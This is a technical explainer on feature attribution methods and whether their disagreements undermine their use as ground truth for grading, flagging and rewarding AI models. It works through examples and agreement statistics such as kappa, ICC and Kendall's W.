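# Can Disagreeing Attribution Methods Serve as Ground Truth for Overseeing Models?

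## Feature attribution and its proposed role in oversight

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It scores each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) by how much that part mattered to the output. Suppose a classifier marks a film review as negative. The attribution might give "dull" a high score, "the" a score near zero, and "brilliant" a score below zero because it counted against the negative label. The procedure that produces the scores is an attribution method, and researchers have proposed dozens over the past decade or so.

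Much of the early interest was in catching models that were right for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the attribution put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

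Researchers now also use attributions for oversight, which means checking or steering what a model does. They use them to grade a model's account of its own reasons, to select answers for human review, and to assign reward during training. These uses treat the attribution as ground truth, the correct answer against which something else is judged. This is a problem because two sound methods can give different scores for the same output, even on a function small enough to work out by hand.

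### Five methods

Here, f(x) is the number to explain, such as the probability the model gives to a label, and x₁ to xₙ are the parts of the input. Several methods also measure contributions against a baseline x′, a neutral input (blank, zero or average). In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) relate this to how people assign blame, which involves comparing the outcome with a case where the cause is absent. For object recognition, they use a black image as the baseline.

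The gradient is the cheapest method to compute:

scoreᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

It is the rate at which the output changes when part i changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays put. Its weak spot is flat ground. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then levels off. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the entire output. Sundararajan and colleagues use this case to motivate Integrated Gradients:

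scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

This is the average gradient for part i along the straight line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the change in part i between the two. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 calls to the model are enough to approximate the integral.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they split a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of attribution methods on them:

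scoreᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over every set S of parts that leaves out i

Here v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. The score for part i is the average change in the output when i is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is defined, this is the only additive attribution with three properties: the scores account for the whole output, an absent part scores zero, and a part never loses score when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. Defining v requires deciding what "absent" means. The part can take its baseline value, or the output can be averaged over values from the data, with or without regard to the parts still present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these definitions give different Shapley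 values when features are correlated. Exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features because each additional feature doubles the number of sets, so most software estimates the scores by sampling.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model g around the input:

choose g to minimise Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

LIME deletes random subsets of the parts, records the output for each damaged input z, fits a linear model that gives more weight to inputs close to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. D is a distance, Ω penalises complicated models, and σ, the kernel width, is chosen by the user and controls how fast the weight falls off with distance. Lundberg and Lee showed that with one particular weighting and no penalty, the same regression computes Shapley values, so LIME and SHAP are more closely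 related than they appear from their formulas.

That leaves leave-one-out ablation. Ablation means removing or replacing part of an input and recording how the output changes, and here one does it a single part at a time:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

The score for part i is the drop in the output when only part i is removed. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied a version of this to sentiment classifiers, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the classifier did better without them. One was "skip", in a positive review that told readers to skip work to see the film.

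### A worked example

Let f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃, which equals 1.3 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0). Here x₁ and x₂ can represent two passages in a prompt that both contain the answer, and x₃ a passage that helps a little. Either answer passage is enough alone, and when both are present, the −x₁x₂ term cancels the second one's contribution.

The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 at the input, and by symmetry the derivative for x₂ is also 0. The derivative for x₃ is 0.3 everywhere. Leave-one-out ablation gives the same scores, because removing only x₁ or only x₂ leaves the output at 1.3, while removing only x₃ lowers it to 1.

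Integrated Gradients follows the line (α, α, α), along which the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − α, which averages 0.5. In the Shapley calculation, x₁ contributes 1 if it is added before x₂ and 0 if it is added after. The two orders are equally common, so the Shapley value of x₁ is also 0.5.

LIME can agree with either side, depending on its kernel width σ. If we fit the linear model to all eight on-off combinations, with straight-line distance and no complexity penalty, x₁ and x₂ each get q/(1 + q), where q = exp(−1/σ²), and x₃ gets 0.3 at any width.

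| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | x₃ |
| Leave-one-out ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | x₃ |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | x₁ and x₂ |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | x₁ and x₂ |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.3 | x₃ |
| LIME, σ = 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.3 | x₁ and x₂ |

The most important feature therefore depends on the method, and for LIME it changes at a kernel width of about 1.09. None of these results is an error. Because x₁ and x₂ can each replace the other, deleting one leaves the output unchanged, while deleting both lowers it from 1.3 to 0.3. The gradient and leave-one-out ablation depend only on the model's behavior near the input, where the other passage is always present. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also depend on its behavior where that passage is missing.

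Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a zero baseline and the input at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly. Although Sundararajan and colleagues developed Integrated Gradients, they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Changing the baseline can also change the attributions from a single method. Sarpong and Commey show that for f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0).

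Real networks can also have redundant inputs like the spare passage. Li and colleagues trained networks on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, using 50-number word vectors, and found that one of the 50 numbers dominated almost every task. When they deleted it and retrained, a different number became dominant. They deleted that one too, and performance did not drop.

### Three uses, and what "ground truth" demands in each

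A self-explanation is a model's statement of what influenced its answer. Grading one requires a label for whether a given piece of the input influenced the answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, get this label by ablation. For example, if a user suggests an answer and the model gives it, they ask the model the same question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counts as influential if the model gives that answer at most once in the four tries, and as non-influential if it gives it three or four times. Cases with two out of four are not scored. A model loses marks for leaving out an influential piece or crediting a non-influential one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train models to predict the results of ablations, using "existing interpretability techniques as a source of ground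 truth".

Each label has to be correct, because a wrong one either penalises a truthful model or passes an untruthful one. It also has to address the same question as the self-explanation. If two passages both contain the answer, as in the earlier example, a model that names both as its grounds would be marked wrong on both under a removal test but would score well against Shapley values. Zhou and colleagues state that their test measures whether the answer depends on the information, so information that merely reinforces an answer counts as non-influential. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its labels from the single most influential word in the input and calls them "pseudo-ground truth", on the view that fully faithful explanations are unavailable.

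Attribution scores can meet a lower standard if they only flag where a reviewer should look. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, score sentences in machine-written summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations. They use attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next. A summary sentence scores high if its attention concentrates on particular passages of the source, and the lowest-scoring sentences go to a clinician. With a medically trained model, withholding the bottom 20% raised the share of supported sentences among the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%. These figures imply that about four in five of the withheld sentences were unsupported, so reviewing them is a decent use of a clinician's time. But more than half of all the unsupported sentences stayed in the summaries. With a general-purpose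 model, the score was only slightly better than chance. The probability that it ranked a supported sentence above an unsupported one was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for the medical model and 0.5 for random ranking.

To serve as ground truth for flagging, an attribution only needs to rank items usefully. Flagged items must be faulty more often than the others, by enough to justify reading them. Individual scores can be wrong, and the attribution doesn't need to describe correctly what the model did. For example, *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) relies on the tendency of invented passages to draw more of their attribution from text the model has already written and less from the documents it was supposed to use.

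High attribution to a model's own earlier words would be an unreliable basis for diagnosis. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) found that, over 120 questions, a model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the user's question 25%. Some of this is bound to happen in sound answers too, because earlier words help to predict the next word. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating such scores as evidence that the prompt did not matter. To learn which part of a source document led to an invented claim, one would hold the generated text fixed and score only the document. *ContextCite* (2024) avoids the problem by using ablation to score passages of the supplied context. It then gives the model the few highest-scoring passages and asks whether the statement is correct, which works better as a check than giving it the whole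 context.

The remaining use of attributions is as a target or reward in training. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a reward model, a second network that scores each step of a language model's reasoning. To reward each token (a word or fragment of one), they define its influence as the drop in the step's reward when a null token replaces it. This is leave-one-out ablation, which would need a separate run of the reward model for every token, so they approximate it with the gradient times the difference between the two tokens' numerical codes. The approximation takes one forward and one backward pass. It would be exact in the three-feature example, because f is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. On the function that levels off at 1, it would give 0 where ablation gives 1.

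Wu and colleagues concede that the scores can be noisy or imprecise, and they limit the scores' effect on the reward. Each token receives the full reward for its step, plus an attribution-based share of up to half that reward. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 40.3% with these token rewards and 28.8% with a reward for the final answer alone. This comparison does not isolate the effect of attribution, because the token rewards also include the step rewards, which the answer-only run lacked.

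Ground truth must meet a stricter standard for training than for grading, because training moves the model towards whatever scores well. Random errors partly average out over many updates, but systematic errors do not, and the model can learn them as if they were the goal. The scores must therefore stay accurate on outputs that the model starts to produce only after training has changed it. One reason to worry is that *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, found that linear attribution did not predict causal importance in two production reward models. It tested internal components of the networks, so the result may not carry over to input words.

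### Where disagreement comes from

When two attributions differ, it helps to check whether the model, the input or the method also differed. If the only change was to the method or to one of its settings, such as the baseline or kernel width, the gap is like the one in the table, and more computation will not close it. The size of such gaps on real models has to be measured.

Estimator noise is the variation between repeated runs of one method on one fixed model and input. It affects methods that sample, such as LIME and most versions of SHAP. For the usual sampling estimate of Shapley values, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so quadrupling the samples halves the typical error. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". Three years later, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputed that kind of confidence, arguing that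 LIME explanations carry uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Retraining a model with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data, can also change its attributions. If x₁ and x₂ always occur together in a dataset, one copy of the model may learn to use x₁ and another to use x₂, with identical predictions on every example. Their attributions will be opposite, and each will be correct for its own copy. Integrated Gradients gives identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function, but these two copies agree only on the data and would give different predictions for an input with x₁ and no x₂.

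Finally, one may compare the overseen model with a reference model, a second model whose attributions serve as a check or a substitute. In Li and colleagues' erasure experiments, three kinds of network were trained on the same film reviews. Deleting the word "greatest" had an average effect of 9.5 in one, 5.6 in another and 0.7 in the simplest. These results may well reflect real differences between the networks. If so, they are evidence against using one network's scores for another, rather than evidence against the attributions. A careless comparison, such as one run of SHAP on one model and one run of LIME on another, mixes all four sources of disagreement, and nobody could tell afterwards which was responsible.

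### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across repetitions, raters or methods, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. The validity of an explanation is usually called faithfulness, which is whether the explanation is correct about what drove the model's output.

Suppose a bathroom scale adds 5 kg to everyone's weight. A 70 kg person who steps on it five times gets readings within 0.1 kg of 75 kg, so the scale is highly reliable but wrong. A second scale from the same faulty batch would give the same readings. Repeating the weighings on both scales would not expose the error, but weighing a 20 kg gym weight would. The scale can still be used to find the heaviest person in a room, which is roughly what a flag requires. It can't be used to decide who weighs more than 72 kg, and a label is that kind of decision.

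Agreement statistics such as kappa and ICC measure reliability. In the three-feature example, the gradient and leave-one-out ablation agree perfectly that x₃ matters most, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly that it matters least. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, states that high agreement between methods "increases confidence" and labels ablation as ground truth. Both are sensible working habits up to a point. Agreement is informative to the extent that the methods could fail independently, but the gradient and leave-one-out ablation both miss the importance of anything that has a substitute nearby. Ablation is ground truth about the effect of the particular ablation performed. Removing the first answer passage correctly shows that the model can do without it, but doesn't show whether the model was using it.

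## How to calculate agreement with kappa and ICC

Agreement statistics such as kappa and ICC are calculated from a table with one row per item and one column per rater. The terms "item" and "rater" come from fields such as medicine, where several doctors might grade the same set of scans. With attributions, the items are the parts of an input, such as the words of a prompt. The raters are the sources of the competing scores, such as five attribution methods, ten copies of a model trained with different seeds, or an overseen model and a reference model.

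The raters should differ in only one respect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order under SHAP across models trained with different seeds, but each seed also had its own test set. With a fixed test set, the figure fell to 23%, so more than a third of the apparent instability came from the evaluation data rather than the models.

Items and raters can also swap roles. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) treats images as the raters and attribution methods as the items, to test whether a measure of explanation quality ranks the methods in the same order across images.

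| Statistic | Data it needs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Categories from two raters | Do the two raters choose the same items more often than chance would produce? |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories from any number of raters | The same, for the whole group |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or scores, with gaps allowed | How much smaller is the disagreement within items than between scores paired at random? |
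| Kendall's W | Rankings | Do the raters put the items in the same order? |
| ICC(3,1) | Scores | Does one rater's score match another's, apart from a constant offset? |
| ICC(2,1) | Scores | Does one rater's score match another's as it stands? |
| ICC(2,k) | Scores | Would the average of these raters match the average of as many others? |

### Agreement between top-k lists

People usually read an attribution as a ranked list of the features that mattered most, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. Cutting the list off at k turns each score into a category: a feature is either in the top k or it isn't. Cohen's kappa compares two raters' categories:

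kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree, on average, if each chose as many items as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

*Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez et al., 2020) gives an example in which two researchers decide which of 15 studies to keep. They agree on 10, or 67%. But one researcher keeps 4 studies and the other keeps 9, so they would agree on 45% by chance, and kappa is 0.39. Fleiss' kappa, which works for any number of raters, uses the pooled rate (13 "keep" decisions out of 30) instead of each researcher's own rate. This raises chance agreement to 51% and lowers kappa to 0.32. The two versions give the same result when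 raters choose at the same rate, as they do with top-k lists of equal length.

For such lists the formula becomes much simpler. Suppose two methods each pick k of d features and share m of them. They disagree on the features that only one of them picked, so

1 − Pₒ = 2(k − m) / d

With random picks, the chance that exactly one method picks a given feature is

1 − Pₑ = 2 (k/d)(1 − k/d)

Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of these two quantities, which simplifies to

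kappa = (m/k − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

Here m/k is the top-k overlap and k/d is the overlap that random picks would give on average.

If two methods share 5 of their top 10 tokens in a 100-token prompt, the overlap is 0.5, chance overlap is 0.1, and kappa is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. The version of the COMPAS reoffending data that attribution studies often use has only seven features. If the methods share 4 of their top 5 there, the overlap is higher, at 0.8, but kappa is lower, at 0.30. This is because chance overlap is 0.71, since any two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three. Random lists would share four or more features 52% of the time, whereas in the 100-token prompt they would share five or more tokens about once in 1,500 tries.

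Kappa also puts some alarming examples in proportion by comparing them with chance. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same refused loan application, and the two top-three lists had no features in common. The German Credit data they used have 16 features, so kappa is −0.23, the lowest possible value for lists of this length. But two random lists would also have no features in common about half the time. From this example alone, the top three features for that applicant are no more repeatable than random picks, although one pair of runs is very little evidence.

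The formula has a longer history in feature selection, the task of choosing which columns of a dataset to keep. Kuncheva's consistency index, which *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) uses to compare sets of genes, is (md − k²) / [k(d − k)], and dividing top and bottom by kd gives the kappa above. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) examined 15 measures of this kind and found that none had all five of the properties they wanted. They proposed their own measure and proved that it equals Fleiss' kappa in general and Kuncheva's index when every list has the same length. Their measure also works for methods that return lists of different lengths, and it comes with confidence intervals. They showed that when an algorithm picks from ten features at random, overlap that isn't corrected for chance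 rises steadily as the lists get longer, while Kuncheva's index stays close to zero.

Hwang and colleagues rank features by the size of the score and ignore its sign, which is common practice. Two methods can then agree that a word was important even if one scores it as supporting the answer and the other as counting against it. If direction matters for the intended use, positive and negative scores need separate lists before agreement is calculated.

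### When one category dominates

Kappa can be close to zero even though the raters nearly always agree, if almost every item belongs to one category. This is known as the prevalence problem. In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had each model convert 215 free-text ultrasound reports into a structured format three times. GPT-4's three versions all received the same grade for 84.2% of the reports, yet a weighted version of Fleiss' kappa was −0.005. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 81.4% and 0.138. Almost every report was in one category, since 99.5% of GPT-4's reports and 96.7% of DeepSeek-R1's were complete and correct by the majority result of the three runs.

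Zhang and colleagues consider the raw agreement rates more meaningful here, and they are for a clinician who wants to know whether to expect a usable report. But kappa correctly shows that the GPT-4 runs' failures overlapped no more than chance would predict, even though the runs failed at a steady rate. If each run had failed on a random 5.6% of the reports, with no report harder than any other, all three would have matched on about 84% of reports, almost exactly the observed 84.2%. Kappa is therefore the better measure for anyone hoping to use one run's failures to flag difficult reports.

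The correction for chance can be large even when kappa stays well above zero. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compares the failures of AI providers' product recommendations, raw agreement was 95.1%. One category dominated, so chance agreement was 93.0% and kappa was 0.29.

Attributions for long inputs have the same problem, since most words in a long prompt matter very little. If two methods each pick 2 tokens out of 100 and have none in common, they still agree on 96 tokens, but their kappa is −0.02. Raw agreement over all tokens is therefore close to useless, and it helps to report agreement on the rare category separately, which for top-k lists is m/k.

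### Agreement on the whole ranking

A top-k list leaves out the order within the list and everything below the cut. Kendall's W uses the full ranking:

W = 12S / [r²(n³ − n)]

Each of r raters ranks n items. Each item's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical.

W has no correction for chance, and people often overlook how much that matters with few raters. Unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/r, which is 0.5 for two raters and 0.1 for ten. Converting W to the average rank correlation between pairs of raters removes the problem:

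average rank correlation = (rW − 1) / (r − 1)

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) applied W to models that explain a car's actions in driving scenes. They used SHAP to rank more than 40 features in each scene. Average W was 0.32 across 100 tree-based models and 0.07 across 32 graph neural networks, which barely agreed. These values correspond to average rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.04.

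When Spieker and colleagues kept only the correct predictions, W for the graph networks doubled to 0.14 and reached 1.00 in some scenes. Some or all of the increase may come from having fewer models left in each scene, rather than from models agreeing more when they are right, because W rises as the number of models, r, falls. With two models, unrelated rankings give an average W of 0.5, and with one model, W is automatically 1.

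### Agreement on the scores themselves

Ranks and lists lose information about how close the scores are. A feature that scores 0.101 under one method and 0.099 under another can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. In *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), four language models judged whether posts about eating disorders touched on certain topics, and their numerical relevance scores agreed better than their yes-or-no labels did.

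The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, works on scores. It is the variance that comes from real differences between items, divided by the total variance. The usual model splits each score into four parts:

score = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual

The item effect is the part of a token's score that the raters share. The rater effect is a constant offset, such as one method scoring every token higher. The residual is everything else, including any tendency of one method to give particular tokens higher scores.

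There are many versions of the ICC. The table in *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* has ten, and some of them have no name in the older notation that this section uses, so anyone reporting an ICC should give the formula. Three versions cover most needs. Write MSI, MSR and MSE for the mean squares (average squared variation) of items, raters and residual, with n items and r raters:

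ICC(3,1) = (MSI − MSE) / [MSI + (r − 1)MSE]

ICC(2,1) = (MSI − MSE) / [MSI + (r − 1)MSE + r(MSR − MSE)/n]

ICC(2,k) = (MSI − MSE) / [MSI + (MSR − MSE)/n]

ICC(3,1) measures consistency because it leaves out the rater effect, while ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement because it counts that effect as error. ICC(2,k) measures the absolute agreement of an average over all the raters. The k in ICC(2,k) is the number of raters, written r here, and is unrelated to the k in top-k.

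Suppose method A scores four tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4, while method B scores them 2, 4, 6 and 8. The rankings are identical, so the rank correlation is 1. The average scores for the four tokens are 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, the two methods' averages are 2.5 and 5, and the grand mean is 3.75. The variance splits as follows:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
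| Tokens | 22.5 | 3 | 7.50 | 3.33 |
| Methods | 12.5 | 1 | 12.50 | 2.92 |
| Residual | 2.5 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

ICC(3,1) is 3.33 / (3.33 + 0.83) = 0.80. ICC(2,1) adds the variance between methods to the denominator, which gives 3.33 / 7.08 = 0.47. ICC(2,k), for the average of the two methods, is 0.64. A constant offset between methods doesn't affect ICC(3,1), but it is below 1 here because B is a stretched copy of A. If B were a shifted copy, with scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6, ICC(3,1) would be exactly 1 and ICC(2,1) would be 0.45.

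Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the absolute-agreement and consistency versions of the ICC instead of choosing one in advance. If the two values are nearly equal, any systematic offset is negligible. If consistency is clearly higher, there is an offset, and the report should include both values. The ratio MSR/MSE tests whether the offset could be due to chance. Here the ratio is 15, above the 5% threshold of 10.1 for a table of this size.

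Whether a difference in scale counts as disagreement depends on the scores' units and how they will be used. Gradients and attention weights have different units, so a difference in size between them is meaningless. They can be made comparable by dividing each method's scores by the sum of their absolute values, or by using ranks. Leave-one-out ablation and Shapley values are both in units of the model's output. If one gives a passage 0.2 and the other 0.4, they disagree about how much of the answer the passage accounts for, and ICC(2,1) is the right choice. ICC(2,1) is also right when a fixed threshold turns scores into labels, because doubling every score would change which passages count as influential. If the scores are only used to send the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to a reviewer, only their order matters. Rescaling each method's scores before computing ICC(2,1) removes differences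 in scale that it is meant to detect, so the result no longer measures absolute agreement between the original scores.

Integrated Gradients attributions and Shapley values both sum to f(x) − f(x′), so with the same baseline their average scores are equal on every input. The methods row of the variance table is then zero, and all the disagreement is in the residual. Whenever ICC(3,1) is positive, ICC(2,1) is therefore at least as high, even if the two methods disagree a good deal, so the lack of a gap between the two ICCs is not evidence that the methods agree.

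Krippendorff's alpha covers categories, ranks and scores with one formula:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The user chooses how alpha measures disagreement. For categories, disagreement is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For scores, it is usually the squared difference. Hughes (2021) explains in *krippendorffsalpha* that, with squared differences, alpha is an ICC for the simplest model, which has no separate rater effect. Alpha for the two methods above is 0.30, lower than either single-rater ICC because both the offset and the stretch reduce it. Alpha's main advantage is that it handles missing scores, for instance when one method can't score some of the tokens. Any token with at least two scores is still included.

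### What counts as chance

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from random picks, but attribution scores rarely look random, even when they are wrong. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, and so do correlated columns in a table.

Suppose each of two methods puts its top 10 tokens in one unbroken run, at a random place in a text of 100 tokens. They will share five or more tokens about 12% of the time, compared with once in 1,500 when each method's ten tokens are scattered at random. Sharing five tokens gives a kappa of 0.44 in both cases, but this is decent evidence of agreement when the tokens are scattered and weak evidence when they form runs.

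A baseline of shuffled scores doesn't solve this. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) measures the average overlap between models with different seeds, then repeats the calculation after shuffling the scores for each recording. Shuffling breaks up the runs, so on average it gives the overlap k/d that is already in the kappa formula. For a better baseline that keeps the runs intact, one can slide one method's scores along the text by a random distance, wrapping round at the end, recalculate the overlap, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real overlap isn't near the top of the resulting distribution, the agreement may be a coincidence of two smooth curves.

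Hwang and colleagues use a stricter reference for rankings. They start from a single ordering and randomly perturb it by varying amounts, so the resulting rankings already agree to some extent. They caution that the range of values this produces is not a confidence interval.

Another approach is to change the items being compared. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) merges each group of adjacent high-scoring tokens into one, keeping only the peak, because counting every token would inflate agreement. For tabular data, the equivalent is to count features from the same correlated group as matches. This can change which method looks best. In *MCIR* (2026), the new method had a lower exact top-30 overlap across random subsamples than three alternatives, including SHAP. When features from the same group counted as matches, it had the highest overlap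 at two of the three subsample sizes. But the groups came from a correlation threshold, and *MCIR* acknowledges that correlated features may not have the same function in a model. Grouping also raises chance overlap by an amount that is hard to derive. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) estimates it from 10,000 simulated random draws.

The choice of k can also affect measured agreement. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that agreement generally rises as k approaches the length of the sentence, and that the effect varies by method. It therefore sets k separately for each attribution, based on the shape of its scores. This increased agreement between the methods, especially for Integrated Gradients. A simpler precaution is to report several cut-offs, as *The Impact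 of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) does by giving overlap at the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%.

Plotting kappa against k is only informative if the chance term changes with k. Spieker and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa for every k from 1 to 20 and reported values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the most influential features, with less agreement as the lists grew. They describe their chance term as following a uniform distribution. If that means chance agreement is always one half, as in the variant of kappa they cite, then models that each picked one feature out of 42 at random would score 0.91, and the score for random picks would fall towards zero by k = 20. The high values they reported would then not show that the models agree on which features matter most.

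### Pooling inputs and calculating intervals

Most studies cover hundreds of inputs, and it's easy to combine them incorrectly. Suppose one prompt has two tokens, which method A scores 1 and 2 and method B scores 2 and 1. On a second prompt, A gives 11 and 12 while B gives 12 and 11. The methods disagree completely about which token matters more in each prompt, and ICC(3,1) is −1 for both. If all four tokens go into one table, ICC(3,1) is 0.98. The pooled figure mostly reflects the higher scores in the second prompt rather than agreement about which token matters more within each prompt.

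The safe procedure is to calculate agreement within each input and then average the results, as Spieker and colleagues did for each driving scene. The spread is also worth reporting. For tree-based models, their W averaged 0.32 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.61 across scenes.

Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole inputs, because resampling tokens treats neighbouring tokens as independent and makes the interval too narrow. Pairwise comparisons between runs are not independent either, as Hwang and colleagues note about their own ten pairs. Five runs give ten pairs but only five runs' worth of information. When there are many seeds and a single input, the intervals of Nogueira and colleagues fit better, since they treat the features as fixed and the lists as the sample.

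Software does not always compute reliable confidence intervals. In Hughes's simulations, a common bootstrap procedure for Krippendorff's alpha produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value only 74% of the time. Small tables give wide intervals even when the method is sound. In one of Hughes's examples, with 12 items and four raters, alpha is 0.74 and the interval runs from 0.46 to 1.00. All four raters disagreed about one item, and removing it raises alpha to 0.86.

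### One rater or an average of many

*Visual explanations for polyp detection* (Hicks, Storås et al., 2022) showed 54 doctors ten gut images, each with a model's prediction and two visual explanations, and asked which explanation was more helpful. Fleiss' kappa was 0.049, so the doctors hardly agreed. The paper also reports an ICC of 0.794 and calls the agreement fair.

Both figures are correct. The ICC of 0.794 is for the average of all 54 doctors, and the ICC for a single doctor was 0.067. The Spearman-Brown formula connects them. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of r raters has reliability

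ρᵣ = rρ / [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.067 and r = 54, this gives 0.79. Another panel of 54 doctors would probably rank the ten cases in a similar order by how often they preferred each explanation. But the 0.79 is almost no help in predicting what the next doctor would prefer. An attribution study with many seeds can mislead in the same way if it reports the reliability of the average over seeds when users will only see the output of one run.

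The formula also gives the number of raters needed to reach a given reliability. If a single attribution has a reliability of 0.4, averaging two gives 0.57, three gives 0.67 and six gives 0.80.

This assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which is doubtful for attribution methods that use the same gradients or the same baseline. Suppose that 20% of the variance in each method's scores is correct signal, 20% is error that all the methods share, and 60% is error specific to each method. The methods will appear to have a reliability of 0.4, because shared error and shared signal look the same in the table. Averaging six methods reduces the specific error from 60% of the original variance to 10%, but leaves the signal and the shared error at 20% each. Spearman-Brown gives a reliability of 0.8, yet only 40% of the variance in the average is signal. Adding more methods of this kind could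 not raise that share above 50%.

### Splitting the error among method, seed and model

Spearman-Brown treats all error as one lump. Generalizability theory, which educational testing has used since the 1970s, gives each source of error its own term. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set it out for people who answer several test questions in front of several examiners. For attributions, tokens take the place of the people, and methods and seeds take the place of the questions and examiners. The generalizability coefficient, G, for ranking tokens is then

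G = σ²(token) / [σ²(token) + σ²(token × method)/a + σ²(token × seed)/b + σ²(residual)/(ab)]

with a methods and b seeds. The term σ²(token × method) is the variance that arises because different methods favour different tokens, and σ²(token × seed) is the same for retrained copies. Using several model architectures adds a token × model term, divided by the number of models, and the residual is then divided by that number too.

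Suppose the four variances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. One method on one model has a G of 0.4. Spearman-Brown would promise 0.8 from any six measurements, but it matters which six:

| Design | G |
|---|---|
| 1 method, 1 seed | 0.40 |
| 1 method, 6 seeds | 0.53 |
| 6 methods, 1 seed | 0.69 |
| 6 methods, 6 seeds | 0.85 |

Running one method on six copies adds little, because every run repeats that method's biases. Education researchers had the same problem with practical exams. Peh and colleagues recount that a person's score depended heavily on which tasks came up, so a reliable score required many tasks.

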